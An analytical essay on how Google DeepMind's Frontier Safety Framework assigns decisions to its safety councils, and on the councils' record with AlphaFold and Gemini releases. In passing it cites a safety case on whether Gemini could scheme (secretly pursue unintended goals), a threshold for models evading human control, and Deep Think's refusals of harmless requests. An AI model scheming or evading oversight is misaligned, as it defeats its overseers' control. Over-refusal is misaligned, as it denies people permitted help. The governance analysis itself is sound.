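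The old list was also narrower than it sounded. The principal purpose of a general-purpose model such as Gemini is not to serve as a weapon, even if an army uses it to plan an attack. It could therefore have been hard to decide whether the old wording excluded much of the military work that some of the company's staff have protested against. The revision matters most for systems designed specifically for weapons or surveillance, which the old list would have excluded most clearly.

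Google still has policies on prohibited uses, which restrict what people may do with its models and features once the company has built them. These policies don't replace the promise in the old principles about what the company itself would build, which gave the council its strongest basis for refusing a project.

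## Which decisions the framework assigns, and to whom

The AI Principles apply to everything the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviews. For the most dangerous capabilities, Google also has the Frontier Safety Framework, which is more specific about what must happen before a release. Only in version 2.0, which was current for less than eight months in 2025, did the framework name both councils among the bodies that approve the company's response to such a capability. The table below compares the decisions in all four versions.

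| Decision | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving a response plan** | No body named | Bodies "such as" the ASC, the RSC "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council | No approval mentioned | No approval mentioned; the plan may change the alert threshold |
| **Putting a model on hold** | "We" would do this or add other protocols | The response plan may do this | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
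| **Judging whether a model has reached a CCL** | No body named | No body named | No body named | No body named |
| **Accepting a safety case or residual risk** | No body named | Unnamed "corporate governance body", before general release | Unnamed "governance function", before external release and some large-scale internal use | Unnamed "governance function", before external release and some high-risk internal use |
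| **Skipping the capability assessment for a small release** | No provision | No provision | No provision | Unnamed "governance function" |
| **Accepting less security than recommended** | No level recommended for each CCL | "We" | "We" | "We" |
| **Reviewing the framework** | Periodic; no body named | The ASC periodically reviews implementation | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies", at least yearly | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies", at least yearly |

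Most of the framework uses "we" without specifying who that is. This matters most for judging whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), which no version assigns to anyone. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind automatically treats a model below every CCL as an acceptable risk. Version 3.1 also requires the model to be below the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). The governance function may therefore never see a model that staff place below the thresholds, so whoever makes that judgement also determines whether there is a formal decision about the risk.

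### Approving a response plan

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), if a model triggered the early-warning tests before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. The framework does not identify who would write the response plan, approve it, or order a pause.

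In version 2.0, Google DeepMind added a requirement that the councils or a similar body approve the plan. The leaders of both councils helped produce this version. Its acknowledgements list Helen King among the people who led the work, and Lila Ibrahim and Shane Legg among those who made substantial contributions.

The timing of this approval mattered as much as who gave it. An alert threshold comes before a CCL, so a council would have seen the plan while there was still time to change course. The provision for halting work was already softer than in version 1.0, where the company said it "would" halt work or take other steps. Now the plan "may" halt work.

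Under version 3.0, the current framework, staff still analyse a model that crosses an alert threshold, consult experts if necessary, and draw up a plan. But the framework no longer requires approval of the plan, or requires staff to send it to anyone outside the group that wrote it. The sentence about putting work on hold is also gone. Google can still halt a project, and the governance function can still refuse to accept a risk before release.

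This leaves a gap in review for models that have crossed an alert threshold but not reached a CCL. Under version 2.0, their response plans would have gone to a governance body. Under version 3.0, staff could judge that such a model had reached no CCL, and its severe risk would count as acceptable without further review. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in this position on cyber risk. Version 3.1 narrows the gap for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for models that might evade human control by giving both areas a TCL that triggers review by the governance function. It sets no TCL for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

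Version 3.1 also changes what a response plan may contain. Earlier versions allowed the company to add capability tests if a model was still far from a CCL. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold, as long as the risks remain acceptable.

Suppose the threshold is six correct solutions to ten hacking exercises. A model solves seven, but experts think it is still far from able to help with a serious attack. If staff add harder exercises, the original warning stays in place and they learn more about the model. If they raise the threshold to nine, the next model can solve eight without triggering a warning. Raising it may be right, since a threshold that every new model crosses soon stops being informative. But it is also the easier option for people who want to launch, and they may sincerely believe that the old threshold was too strict.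 An approver from outside that group would be useful, but version 3.1 does not require one.

### Accepting the risk that remains

The framework never assigned the councils, by name, the decision closest to approving a release. Even version 2.0 said only that an "appropriate corporate governance body" had to find the safety case adequate before the company made a model generally available. The passage on response plans uses similar wording, which suggests that Google DeepMind meant the same group of committees.

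Version 2.0 applied the rule only to general availability, defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses, so Google could have offered a dangerous model to a restricted group of customers without this approval. Version 3.0 extended the rule to all external deployments of a model at a CCL. It also covered large-scale use within Google of models that could speed up or automate AI research.

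In version 3.1, the test for internal use is whether the use is high-risk, and Google DeepMind's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. The new rule would probably cover ten engineers using such a model to redesign the controls on who can enter Google's systems, which the old rule might not have covered. It probably wouldn't cover thousands of employees using the same model to summarise meetings, though the old rule might have. The change seems sensible, because ten people with access to the right systems can do more damage than thousands taking notes. But Google DeepMind does not assign anyone to decide which uses are high-risk.

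In version 3.0, the governance function had to judge whether a safety case was adequate, but in version 3.1 it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using the safety case as evidence. This is closer to what a reviewer should be asking, because an excellent safety case can still show that a model is too dangerous. It also gives the reviewer more discretion. Two people can usually agree that a safety case has left out an important kind of attack, but they may never agree on how much risk to tolerate in exchange for a useful product.

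Google DeepMind also slightly weakened its claim about what this process would achieve. In version 3.0, it wrote that the process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, but it dropped the word "reliably" in version 3.1.

The framework separately recommends a level of protection for the weights of models at each CCL. The company may accept less if it judges ("we otherwise assess") that existing protection is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The framework does not mention the governance function in either exception. An open release would still need that function's approval as an external deployment, but a decision to keep a model under weaker protection inside Google might not.

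### Releasing a model to a few testers

Under a footnote to version 3.1, the governance function may waive the capability assessment for a small, low-risk release. It may do so even if the model has reached a CCL, but then it must also have a safety case.

This is somewhat circular, because the assessment is meant to find out how dangerous the model is, yet the governance function has to judge the danger before deciding that the assessment is unnecessary. It could have other evidence, such as tests of an earlier version or of the unfinished model. It could also assume the worst about the model's abilities and ask whether fifty vetted testers, under contract and close monitoring, could do serious harm with it. That can be sound reasoning, and outside testers may find dangers that Google's staff have missed.

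The definition of a low-risk deployment is less reassuring because it doesn't address who the testers are or how well they protect their accounts. Google DeepMind's glossary describes it only as a small, private release restricted to particular external groups or organisations. A small release to a company with poor security could be more dangerous than a larger one to careful researchers. The governance function can take this into account, so the safety of the exception depends largely on how competent the function is and whether it is willing to refuse.

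The new exception in Version 3.1 partly restores a freedom the company had under Version 2.0. That version required approval only for general availability, so the company could share a model with a few testers without a governance body's permission. Version 3.0 was the strictest of the four on this point because it required a risk assessment before the first external deployment, with no exception. Version 3.1 relaxed that rule but made someone responsible for using the exception.

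Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public in September 2026, Digital Journal reported. It could conceivably have relied on the footnote if the first group of users was small enough, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the following month, includes assessments against both CCLs and TCLs. The report's date does not establish whether staff finished these assessments before the first outside users received the model.

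### Reviewing the framework itself

Version 2.0 made the ASC responsible for checking whether the company followed the framework's rules. It did so in a single sentence, with no fixed interval and no description of what the review had to cover.

Version 3.0 replaced this sentence with a fuller procedure. At least once a year, the company must assess whether the framework is still appropriate and whether staff have followed it. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework or compliance with it has seriously weakened. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment and any new version of the framework.

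The annual assessment is better than the periodic review in most respects, because a yearly deadline is harder to forget and the company must now examine its own compliance. However, the framework no longer names the reviewer. If the ASC still does the work, it has expertise in extreme risks but may be checking its own decisions. A separate compliance committee would be more independent but might have less expertise. Google DeepMind has not published the results of any such assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found that staff had broken a rule.

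The company also weakened its commitment to updating the framework between the last two versions. In version 3.0, it commits to updating the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it commits only to reviewing it that often, which may lead to no changes. That seems reasonable, since an unnecessary annual rewrite would help nobody.

### The governance paragraph in version 3.1

Version 2.0 had a short section on governance, and version 3.0 had none. Version 3.1 restored the section as a single three-sentence paragraph. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The paragraph mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, along with escalation procedures, but does not identify anyone to whom a question would be escalated.

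The most direct criticism comes from *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the Frontier Risk article that called this section "thin". Its author objects that readers can't learn who makes each decision, who can stop a release, how a case reaches someone more senior, or how Google settles disputes between its own teams. The author is on a team at the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, but the article is not GovAI's official position. Google DeepMind thanked GovAI for its input on version 2.0, so the criticism comes from people who know the framework well.

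The criticism is largely right, but version 3.1 does allow someone to block certain deployments, because a model at a CCL or TCL can't go to outside users until the governance function accepts the remaining risk. The framework doesn't specify who that is or whether a superior can reverse the decision. Safety reviewers might consider a risk too high when the lawyers find no legal obstacle and an executive has already promised the model to a large customer. The reviewers' refusal stops the launch if they are the governance function, but if they only advise it, the executive may have more influence over the outcome than they do.

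The governance function could be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. It would be odd for another body to make the final judgement about severe risk without involving the forum. But the governance function must also approve some internal uses, which involve no launch and would fit more naturally with a safety committee. The term may well cover several bodies, each handling a different kind of decision. Google described its governance forums in the February 2026 *Progress Report*, two months before version 3.1, without mentioning the RSC or the ASC.

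Google has a reasonable argument for leaving some of this out. Companies reorganise often, so a framework that named every committee would soon be out of date. Publishing the names of individual reviewers could also expose them to lobbying or harassment. But Google could still name an office or explain how an appeal works. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind identified three possible approvers and a reviewer in two sentences.

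### Why the names disappeared

Google DeepMind did not explain the removal in version 3.0, which lists the earlier versions by date but not their changes. The change log in version 3.1 covers only that version's revisions. When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". That makes the removal of the governance section more puzzling, and any explanation has to rely on the documents' wording and timing.

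The least favourable explanation, which several changes support, is that Google wanted less accountability. It removed the committees' names at the same time as the requirement to approve response plans and the sentence about halting work, leaving outsiders with fewer specific promises to hold it to. If the company had only wanted to avoid naming committees, it could have kept the approval requirement and written "an appropriate governance body".

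Version 3.0 also strengthened some of Google's commitments. It required safety case approval for more releases, introduced an annual compliance check, and dropped a warning that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A company trying to free itself from its commitments would probably have kept that warning. Removing the councils' names also reduced accountability less than it appears, because the words "such as" in version 2.0 meant that neither council was ever guaranteed a role.

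Another possible explanation for the councils' removal is that responsibility was moving from Google DeepMind to Google as a whole. The Frontier Risk article says that version 3.1, unlike earlier versions, refers to "Google" rather than "Google DeepMind", but this change had already appeared in version 3.0. The change is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main text of version 2.0 used "Google DeepMind" only in the names of the two councils and otherwise referred to Google's models and practices. Removing the councils also removed that name, so its absence isn't separate evidence of why they were dropped.

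There is some other support for this explanation. Version 2.0 already included a Google-wide council among its examples, and version 3.0 defines its highest AI research threshold by the work of researchers "at Google". A regulator would also care more about the company that supplies a model than about the division that built it. But Google still described the Launch Review forum as Google DeepMind's in February 2026, which suggests that the laboratory had kept at least part of the decision.

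There is stronger evidence for legal caution. In July 2025, two months before version 3.0, an expert group completed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Under the Code, a company must reassess its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or its own compliance has been "materially undermined". Version 3.0 uses both phrases for its annual review. It also adopts the term "systemic risk", which is central to the Code. Like the Code, it says staff need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Whoever drafted version 3.0 almost certainly had the Code in mind.

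Lawyers have reason to prefer general terms in such a document. If a framework said that a named council would approve every response plan, one missed meeting would be a breach, provable from the minutes. Saying only that an appropriate function will decide also lets the company reorganise its committees without publishing a new version. The Frontier Risk article also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI published separate documents to meet their legal duties, while Google DeepMind does not appear to have done so. Its framework therefore has to explain Google's safety policy to the public and also serve as evidence of compliance, which would encourage cautious drafting.

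The Code also complicates this explanation, because it requires more information about governance than version 3.0 contains. A company trying only to comply would have expanded the governance section. Google may have put the details in a fuller version for regulators, since the Code requires companies to give the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, "unredacted" access to their frameworks. No public evidence shows whether it did.

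Finally, the names may have disappeared simply because someone reorganised the document. Version 3.0 had a new structure and no longer included the long list of acknowledgements. Version 2.0 already didn't name who approved safety cases, so an editor might have wanted consistent terms. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, treats the new governance paragraph in version 3.1 as one of three editorial changes, alongside the glossary and the fuller account of risk management. But editing for consistency doesn't explain why a rule requiring approval disappeared.

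Google most likely removed the councils' names out of legal caution, and perhaps also to speak for the company as a whole. Legal caution could also explain why it stopped promising to have response plans approved, since every promise carries some legal risk. Dropping that promise matters more than removing the names, because Google could name the councils again without restoring any outside check on the people who write a response plan.

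### What the law requires

When version 2.0 came out, the framework was essentially a voluntary commitment. Governments have since begun to require frameworks like it, and some of the new rules cover internal oversight.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law aimed at the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a week after version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework appeared, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Because implementation is required, a company that ignores its own framework is breaking the law as well as a published promise.

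SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer sets up internal governance controls, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Version 3.0, which was still current when the law took effect in January 2026, had rules for a governance function but did not describe the wider structure. Version 3.1 added a paragraph describing that structure in April. Compliance with SB 53 is a plausible reason for the addition, but Google has not confirmed it.

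The paragraph probably comes close to meeting California's requirement, if only because the requirement is so general. Google states that it has a governance structure and lists the kinds of review involved. A critic could reply that a description should explain how the controls work, which this one doesn't. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found only partial or vague alignment. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as Brookings notes, and that protection could be more useful than the published description if an employee saw a manager ignore the governance function.

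The European Code requires a signatory's framework to contain "a description of how systemic risk responsibility is allocated". In its paragraph, Google states that responsibility is allocated but does not describe how. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that under the Code, developers should assign responsibility for these risks at multiple levels, including oversight. Google's phrase "across all levels of the organization" closely matches that expectation but does not name the levels. On its public wording alone, the paragraph falls short of the Code. It would be adequate only if the AI Office accepted a very general description or had received a more detailed one.

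The Code is voluntary, and Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. Regulators may therefore take some time to test how much detail they can demand.

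The Code also requires each update to a framework to include a change log describing "how and why" the company changed it. The public text of version 3.0 has no such log. The log in version 3.1 lists six changes and gives a reason for only one, the stronger security level. If Google had fully applied this rule to version 3.0, it would have had to explain why that version no longer included the councils and their approval of response plans.

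New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. To meet that deadline, a developer needs to have settled in advance who decides whether an incident is critical. If an engineer discovers on a Friday evening that a model has helped with a serious attack, someone must be able to make that decision over the weekend. Google's "escalation procedures" may cover this well, but the phrase alone doesn't show who would decide.

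Illinois goes beyond disclosure with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under version 2.0, an auditor could have asked for the minutes of the meeting at which a council approved a response plan, although Google could have answered that another committee had approved it. Under version 3.1, the auditor would first have to ask who the governance function was, then look for evidence that it accepted the risk before the release. The short public paragraph need not hinder the audit if Google's internal rules clearly identify that function. If they don't, the auditor would have good reason to challenge Google's statement that responsibilities are "clearly defined".

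## What is publicly known of the councils' decisions

Outsiders have to piece together the councils' decisions from launch announcements, model cards and safety reports. These documents connect the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), or the committee that probably became it, with the release of AlphaFold, a watermarking tool and several models. The AGI Safety Council (ASC) is not publicly known to have made a decision about any particular system.

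### The AlphaFold release

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2022) still give the fullest account of a single decision. In 2020, DeepMind was preparing AlphaFold for CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have only recently worked out. Staff realised that the system might do very well and began to consider how to share it. They lacked expertise in many of the possible risks, so they consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

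The staff were initially cautious because they worried that somebody could use AlphaFold to cause harm, deliberately or by accident. The experts' advice made it clearer that the system would not make causing harm meaningfully easier, because many practical barriers remained, though future advances would also need careful assessment. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access.

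Staff had also considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. A wrong structure could waste months of a laboratory's time. The outside experts persuaded them to publish these predictions with a confidence score for each part of the structure. A low score is more informative than a blank space because it shows biologists which parts of the protein need another method.

The Institutional Review Committee then endorsed a set of open releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with the source code, and worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute on a free database that clearly labels the less reliable regions of each structure. The database at first included every protein in the human body, and by September 2022 it held more than 200 million structures. DeepMind also partnered with groups working on neglected diseases, because the experts had warned that the benefits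 might otherwise go mainly to well-funded fields. DeepMind said in 2022 that it knew of no misuse.

This is better evidence of careful consultation than of a powerful committee. The only known change of plan came from the outside experts. The company did not say whether the committee had asked for the consultation, objected to the original idea or altered the final plan. The committee's endorsement still mattered, because nobody can recall source code once other people have copied it. But the decision was fairly easy, since many of the experts wanted an open release and it was likely to improve DeepMind's reputation. Koray Kavukcuoglu and Lila Ibrahim, who helped write the account, were senior executives with an interest in showing that the process worked.

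### SynthID

In its 2023 reply to the British government, Google DeepMind wrote that the RSC can act as "a catalyst for developing novel mitigations". Its example was SynthID, which watermarks AI-generated content so that others can identify it.

This could describe very different events. The council might have refused to recommend an image generator until its developers found a way to mark the pictures, in which case SynthID would be the only known condition it has imposed. Or a member might have suggested trying watermarking at a meeting, and interested researchers might have taken up the idea. The company did not identify the model under review or explain what the council had recommended. It also had a good reason to choose this example, because identifying AI-generated material was one of the topics its reply had to address.

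Even if the council only made a suggestion, it influenced something the company later built and launched. Its reviews of early multimodal models also led researchers to develop new tests for bias. Both results were useful, but neither is evidence that the council delayed a release.

### Gemini models that crossed an alert threshold

The record for Gemini models is more regular, because Google publishes results from its tests for dangerous capabilities. The table below lists four models that crossed at least one alert threshold. The results for the two Gemini 2.5 models come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Those for Gemini 3 Pro come from Google DeepMind's report on that model, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, which quotes the model card. "CBRN" stands for chemical,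 biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Model | Date of document | Alert thresholds crossed | Critical Capability Level (CCL) reached? | Who decided, in the company's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | May 2025 | Cyber | No | The RSC "made release decisions"; no approver named for the response plan |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think** | August 2025 | Cyber and CBRN | Cyber: no. CBRN: not ruled out at launch | The RSC "reviewed" the safety case and "made release decisions" |
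| **Gemini 3 Pro** | November 2025 | Cyber | No | "We" |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | Last updated July 2026 | Cyber | Cyber: no | "We" |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of these models to cross the cyber threshold. In the May 2025 model card, Google said it was "putting in place a response plan", which included more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Version 2.0 of the framework required a governance body, such as one of the councils, to approve such a plan. Google did not say whether any body had approved it yet, or which one.

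People had been using an experimental version of the model since late March, when it launched without a model card, as Fortune reported. By Google's own description, the plan was still unfinished more than a month later. The model was still below the CCL, so this doesn't mean that anyone broke the rules. Google seems to have carried out the plan, because by August it reported that it had deployed safeguards against cyber misuse and was testing more often.

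Both Gemini 2.5 model cards state that the RSC "made release decisions", but the technical report Google published between them uses the weaker verb "informs". The two cards have identical sentences about the RSC, which staff probably copied from a standard text. These sentences are reasonable evidence that the council considered both models, but weak evidence that it made the final decision on either.

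The reports on later models are less specific about who decided, even though the models were better at hacking. On Google's benchmark of key cyber skills, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges. Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, apparently on much the same set. Google had by then added 13 harder challenges, none of which Gemini 3 Pro could complete from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had crossed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL, and wrote that "we deemed" it acceptable for deployment.

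That conclusion may well be right, since hacking exercises are easier than attacks on well-defended organisations. But it depended on giving more weight to the new challenges than to a large improvement on the old ones, and it would be useful to know whether anyone outside the testing group questioned this. Version 3.0 was in force by then and the model was below every CCL, so perhaps neither council had to consider the result.

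Like Google's, some other AI companies' decisions are hard to attribute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is the most informative case, because Google released it without knowing whether it had reached a CCL. The model is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several possible answers in parallel before it replies. A model would reach the CCL in question, which concerned CBRN weapons, if it gave an attacker with few resources "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

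Google ran its full set of tests because Deep Think differed so much from the models it had already assessed. The model beat its predecessors on three external sets of multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Such questions test whether a model knows things an attacker would need, but not whether it could guide somebody through an attack. To test this, Google asked eight internal and seven external experts to seek the model's help with specific attack scenarios. They estimated that it would help an attacker substantially more than web searches would with some parts of the process. Mainly because of their findings and the model's general ability, Google concluded that Deep Think had crossed the CBRN alert threshold.

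Google said it needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL. Independent testers, who had provided only interim results, found that Deep Think was more capable in some respects but still made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google had run its own tests on a preliminary version of the Deep Think algorithm that differed slightly from the one it gave users, but it did not believe the differences affected its assessment.

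At this point, version 2.0 required a governance body to approve a response plan. The model card does not mention a plan for CBRN risks, but it describes the kind of safeguards such a plan would contain. Google added measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers and limited how heavily people could use it. An automated system flagged suspicious conversations for human reviewers, including weapons experts, and Google could disable the accounts of people who misused the model. The security of the model's weights already met the framework's recommended standard for this CCL.

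Staff may have written a separate response plan that a council approved, or they may have treated the safety case as the plan, since they were preparing to release the model anyway. Combining the two would save time, but a response plan can still propose waiting, whereas staff have usually decided that they want to release the model before a council reads their safety case.

According to Google, the RSC then reviewed the safety case before launch, "As per the Frontier Safety Framework". Version 2.0 of the framework did not specify which body would judge safety cases, so Google's statement is the best available evidence that the RSC did so in at least one case.

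"Reviewed" is still weaker than the framework's requirement that the governance body find the safety case adequate. The RSC probably did find it adequate, since Google launched the model afterwards and mentioning the review would have been seriously misleading if the council had rejected the argument. But the date of the meeting and any objections or conditions from the members are not public, and the model card doesn't show how thorough the review was.

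The council also had evidence about more ordinary harms. In the assurance evaluations, Deep Think was about as safe as Gemini 2.5 Pro or safer, and the Gemini 2.5 family met Google's "launch thresholds" for child safety, though the figures are not in the card. The model's main known fault was that it sometimes refused harmless requests. In Google's automated tests of whether it could follow instructions while remaining safe, it scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whoever approved the release accepted that the model would be somewhat less helpful in this respect.

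The safety case was an internal document, so the quality of the council's review is hard to judge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) shows what careful outside readers can find in another Google DeepMind safety case. It examines the company's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months.

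One premise of that argument was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. The failure involved no concealment. The update went through a privileged channel, and the ordinary checks failed. The reviewers praised the safety case for being unusually explicit, and they could find this weakness only because Google DeepMind had published the case. It is unknown whether the RSC scrutinized the Deep Think argument anywhere near as closely.

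The same reviewers read the framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but could not tell whether the company had used the scheming argument in deciding to release the model or had written it only as exploratory research. A published safety case therefore does not by itself show that a council relied on it.

The Deep Think card does not mention the ASC, which is surprising because a weapon that could kill large numbers of people is plainly an extreme risk. However, version 2.0 did not require both councils to take part, and the ASC may have advised the RSC without the card mentioning it. A simpler explanation is that the RSC handles current models even when the danger is extreme, while the ASC concentrates on more general questions about AGI. One case is not enough to be confident of this.

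The decision itself is harder to assess. In its 2023 reply, Google DeepMind said that where evidence was scarce and uncertainty high, it would be "restrained and cautious" in developing and deploying models. It could have delayed Deep Think's release until it had the further study and the outside testers' final results. Instead, it assumed that the model might have reached the CCL and added safeguards before releasing it. That was a cautious way to release the model, and the safeguards may have reduced the risk enough. But a council that took the 2023 statement seriously should at least have discussed a delay, and it is not publicly known whether the RSC discussed one.

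In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that later analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the CCL. This makes the release look better in hindsight, but the council could not have relied on the analysis because it was not yet finished. The company did not name who made the final judgement.

Google DeepMind had also changed its standard in the meantime. Version 3.0 tied the CBRN level more closely to the additional harm a model could be expected to cause, and less closely to the model's abilities. Google DeepMind did not make clear which standard it had applied to Deep Think. Under the new standard, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross even the alert threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology tests. There is a good case for measuring expected harm, because that is what people care about. But when a company changes its standard shortly after a model has come close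 to the old one, it would help to have a named body confirm that the change was justified.

### The restricted releases of Gemini 4

Google briefly withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026. It seems to have planned this delay, although a safety council might demand a similar one. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that Google was giving the model first to trusted cyber defenders, who protect computer systems from attack, and would give it to others later. On 13 October, thirteen days after the first announcement, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. On the same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

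Google then released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in much the same way. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 29 October that the model was available only to cyber defenders. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 10 November.

Two delays of about two weeks look more like a standard launch procedure than a response to late objections. A head start also helps defenders, who can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use the same model to exploit them. One of the councils may have recommended this procedure, or may have wanted extra time to check the safeguards on the public version. Either would be a real influence on a launch, but it is unclear from the announcements who had the idea.

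Zorz reports that defenders received the early release of Argon without its cyber safeguards, so that release needed its own safety judgement. Giving a powerful model to a small group is often safer than giving it to everyone, but less so when the group gets a more dangerous version.

### Whether a council has ever refused

All these systems reached users. Neither council is publicly known to have refused or delayed any of them, or to have attached a specific condition to a release. The one possible exception is SynthID, which may have begun as such a condition.

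This is partly because Google writes model cards for the models it releases. If a council had stopped a model completely, there would probably be no card to mention it. A cancelled research project might also leave no paper.

In 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that members of the company's review committee "regularly" suggested research and applications "to change or slow". But the article's only detailed example is AlphaFold, where the consultation led the company to publish more than it had first intended.

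No refusals are publicly known, which is what one would expect if a council never blocked anything. Its members might always decide that one more safeguard was enough, or keep their doubts to themselves because they expected a more senior executive to overrule them. Launches would then go ahead as planned even if the council met regularly and read every assessment.

A strict and effective council could have the same record. Suppose developers want to release a model that gives detailed answers about dangerous viruses. The staff who help write the assessment know the council would object, so they warn the developers, who add a filter and limit access to the riskiest features. By the time the council meets, its members have little left to oppose. Similarly, the high pass rate in doctoral examinations doesn't show that examiners have no standards, because a good supervisor doesn't let students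 submit a thesis that is likely to fail.

SynthID and the new tests for bias fit this more favourable explanation, because in both cases a review led to new work without any known refusal. The Deep Think safeguards fit it less clearly, since staff might have added them only because the framework called for them. All three examples come from the company, which would want to publicise them whether its council was strict or lenient. They make it likely that the RSC has some influence over how Google DeepMind builds and releases its models, but they do not show that it has ever stopped something the company badly wanted to do.

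The best evidence that the councils influence decisions would be a case in which an objection clearly set the company back, for example by making it miss a launch date or drop a valuable feature. Google could also publish how many proposals each council considered in a year, how many it sent back and how many the developers withdrew. A low number of refusals would be much more reassuring if a fifth of proposals had changed substantially after a council's first comments. Google could release these totals without describing any unreleased product.

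## Who stands above the councils, up to Alphabet's board

If a council objected to a launch that the developers wanted, someone senior to both would have to decide, but Google has not published a procedure for this. Company documents name most of the people and committees above the councils, up to Alphabet's board and the two founders who control its election, but rarely state who reports to whom. Several of the links between them are therefore inferences from job titles and committee charters.

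### Inside Google DeepMind

The councils' leaders presumably answer to the head of the laboratory. That was Demis Hassabis until August 2026, when he became chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day management. No public document confirms that Lila Ibrahim, Helen King or Shane Legg reported to Hassabis on council business. Ibrahim probably did, because a chief operating officer normally works for the chief executive, but she has since changed jobs. It is less clear whether Legg reports to Hassabis, who now spends more of his time on AGI strategy, or to Kavukcuoglu, who runs the teams that build the models.

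In February 2025, Tom Lue was both the laboratory's head of governance and its general counsel. He and King spoke for the company about version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). A head of governance would normally decide how cases reach committees and who keeps the records, so Lue may have had considerable influence over the councils' daily work. Combining the two jobs makes sense when governments are starting to regulate safety procedures. But a general counsel's client is the company, and a careful lawyer may prefer that nobody write down an objection that could come up in court. Whether Lue sat on either council, or could settle a dispute, is not public.

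Suppose the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) recommends holding back a model for a month, but a product team plans to announce it next week. If the team belongs to Google DeepMind, the lab's head can presumably decide, perhaps through the Launch Review forum. If the team belongs to another part of Google, such as Search, its managers probably don't report to the lab's head, so the first person in charge of both sides would be Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Only a serious disagreement would reach him, and managers much lower down would probably settle most disputes by compromise.

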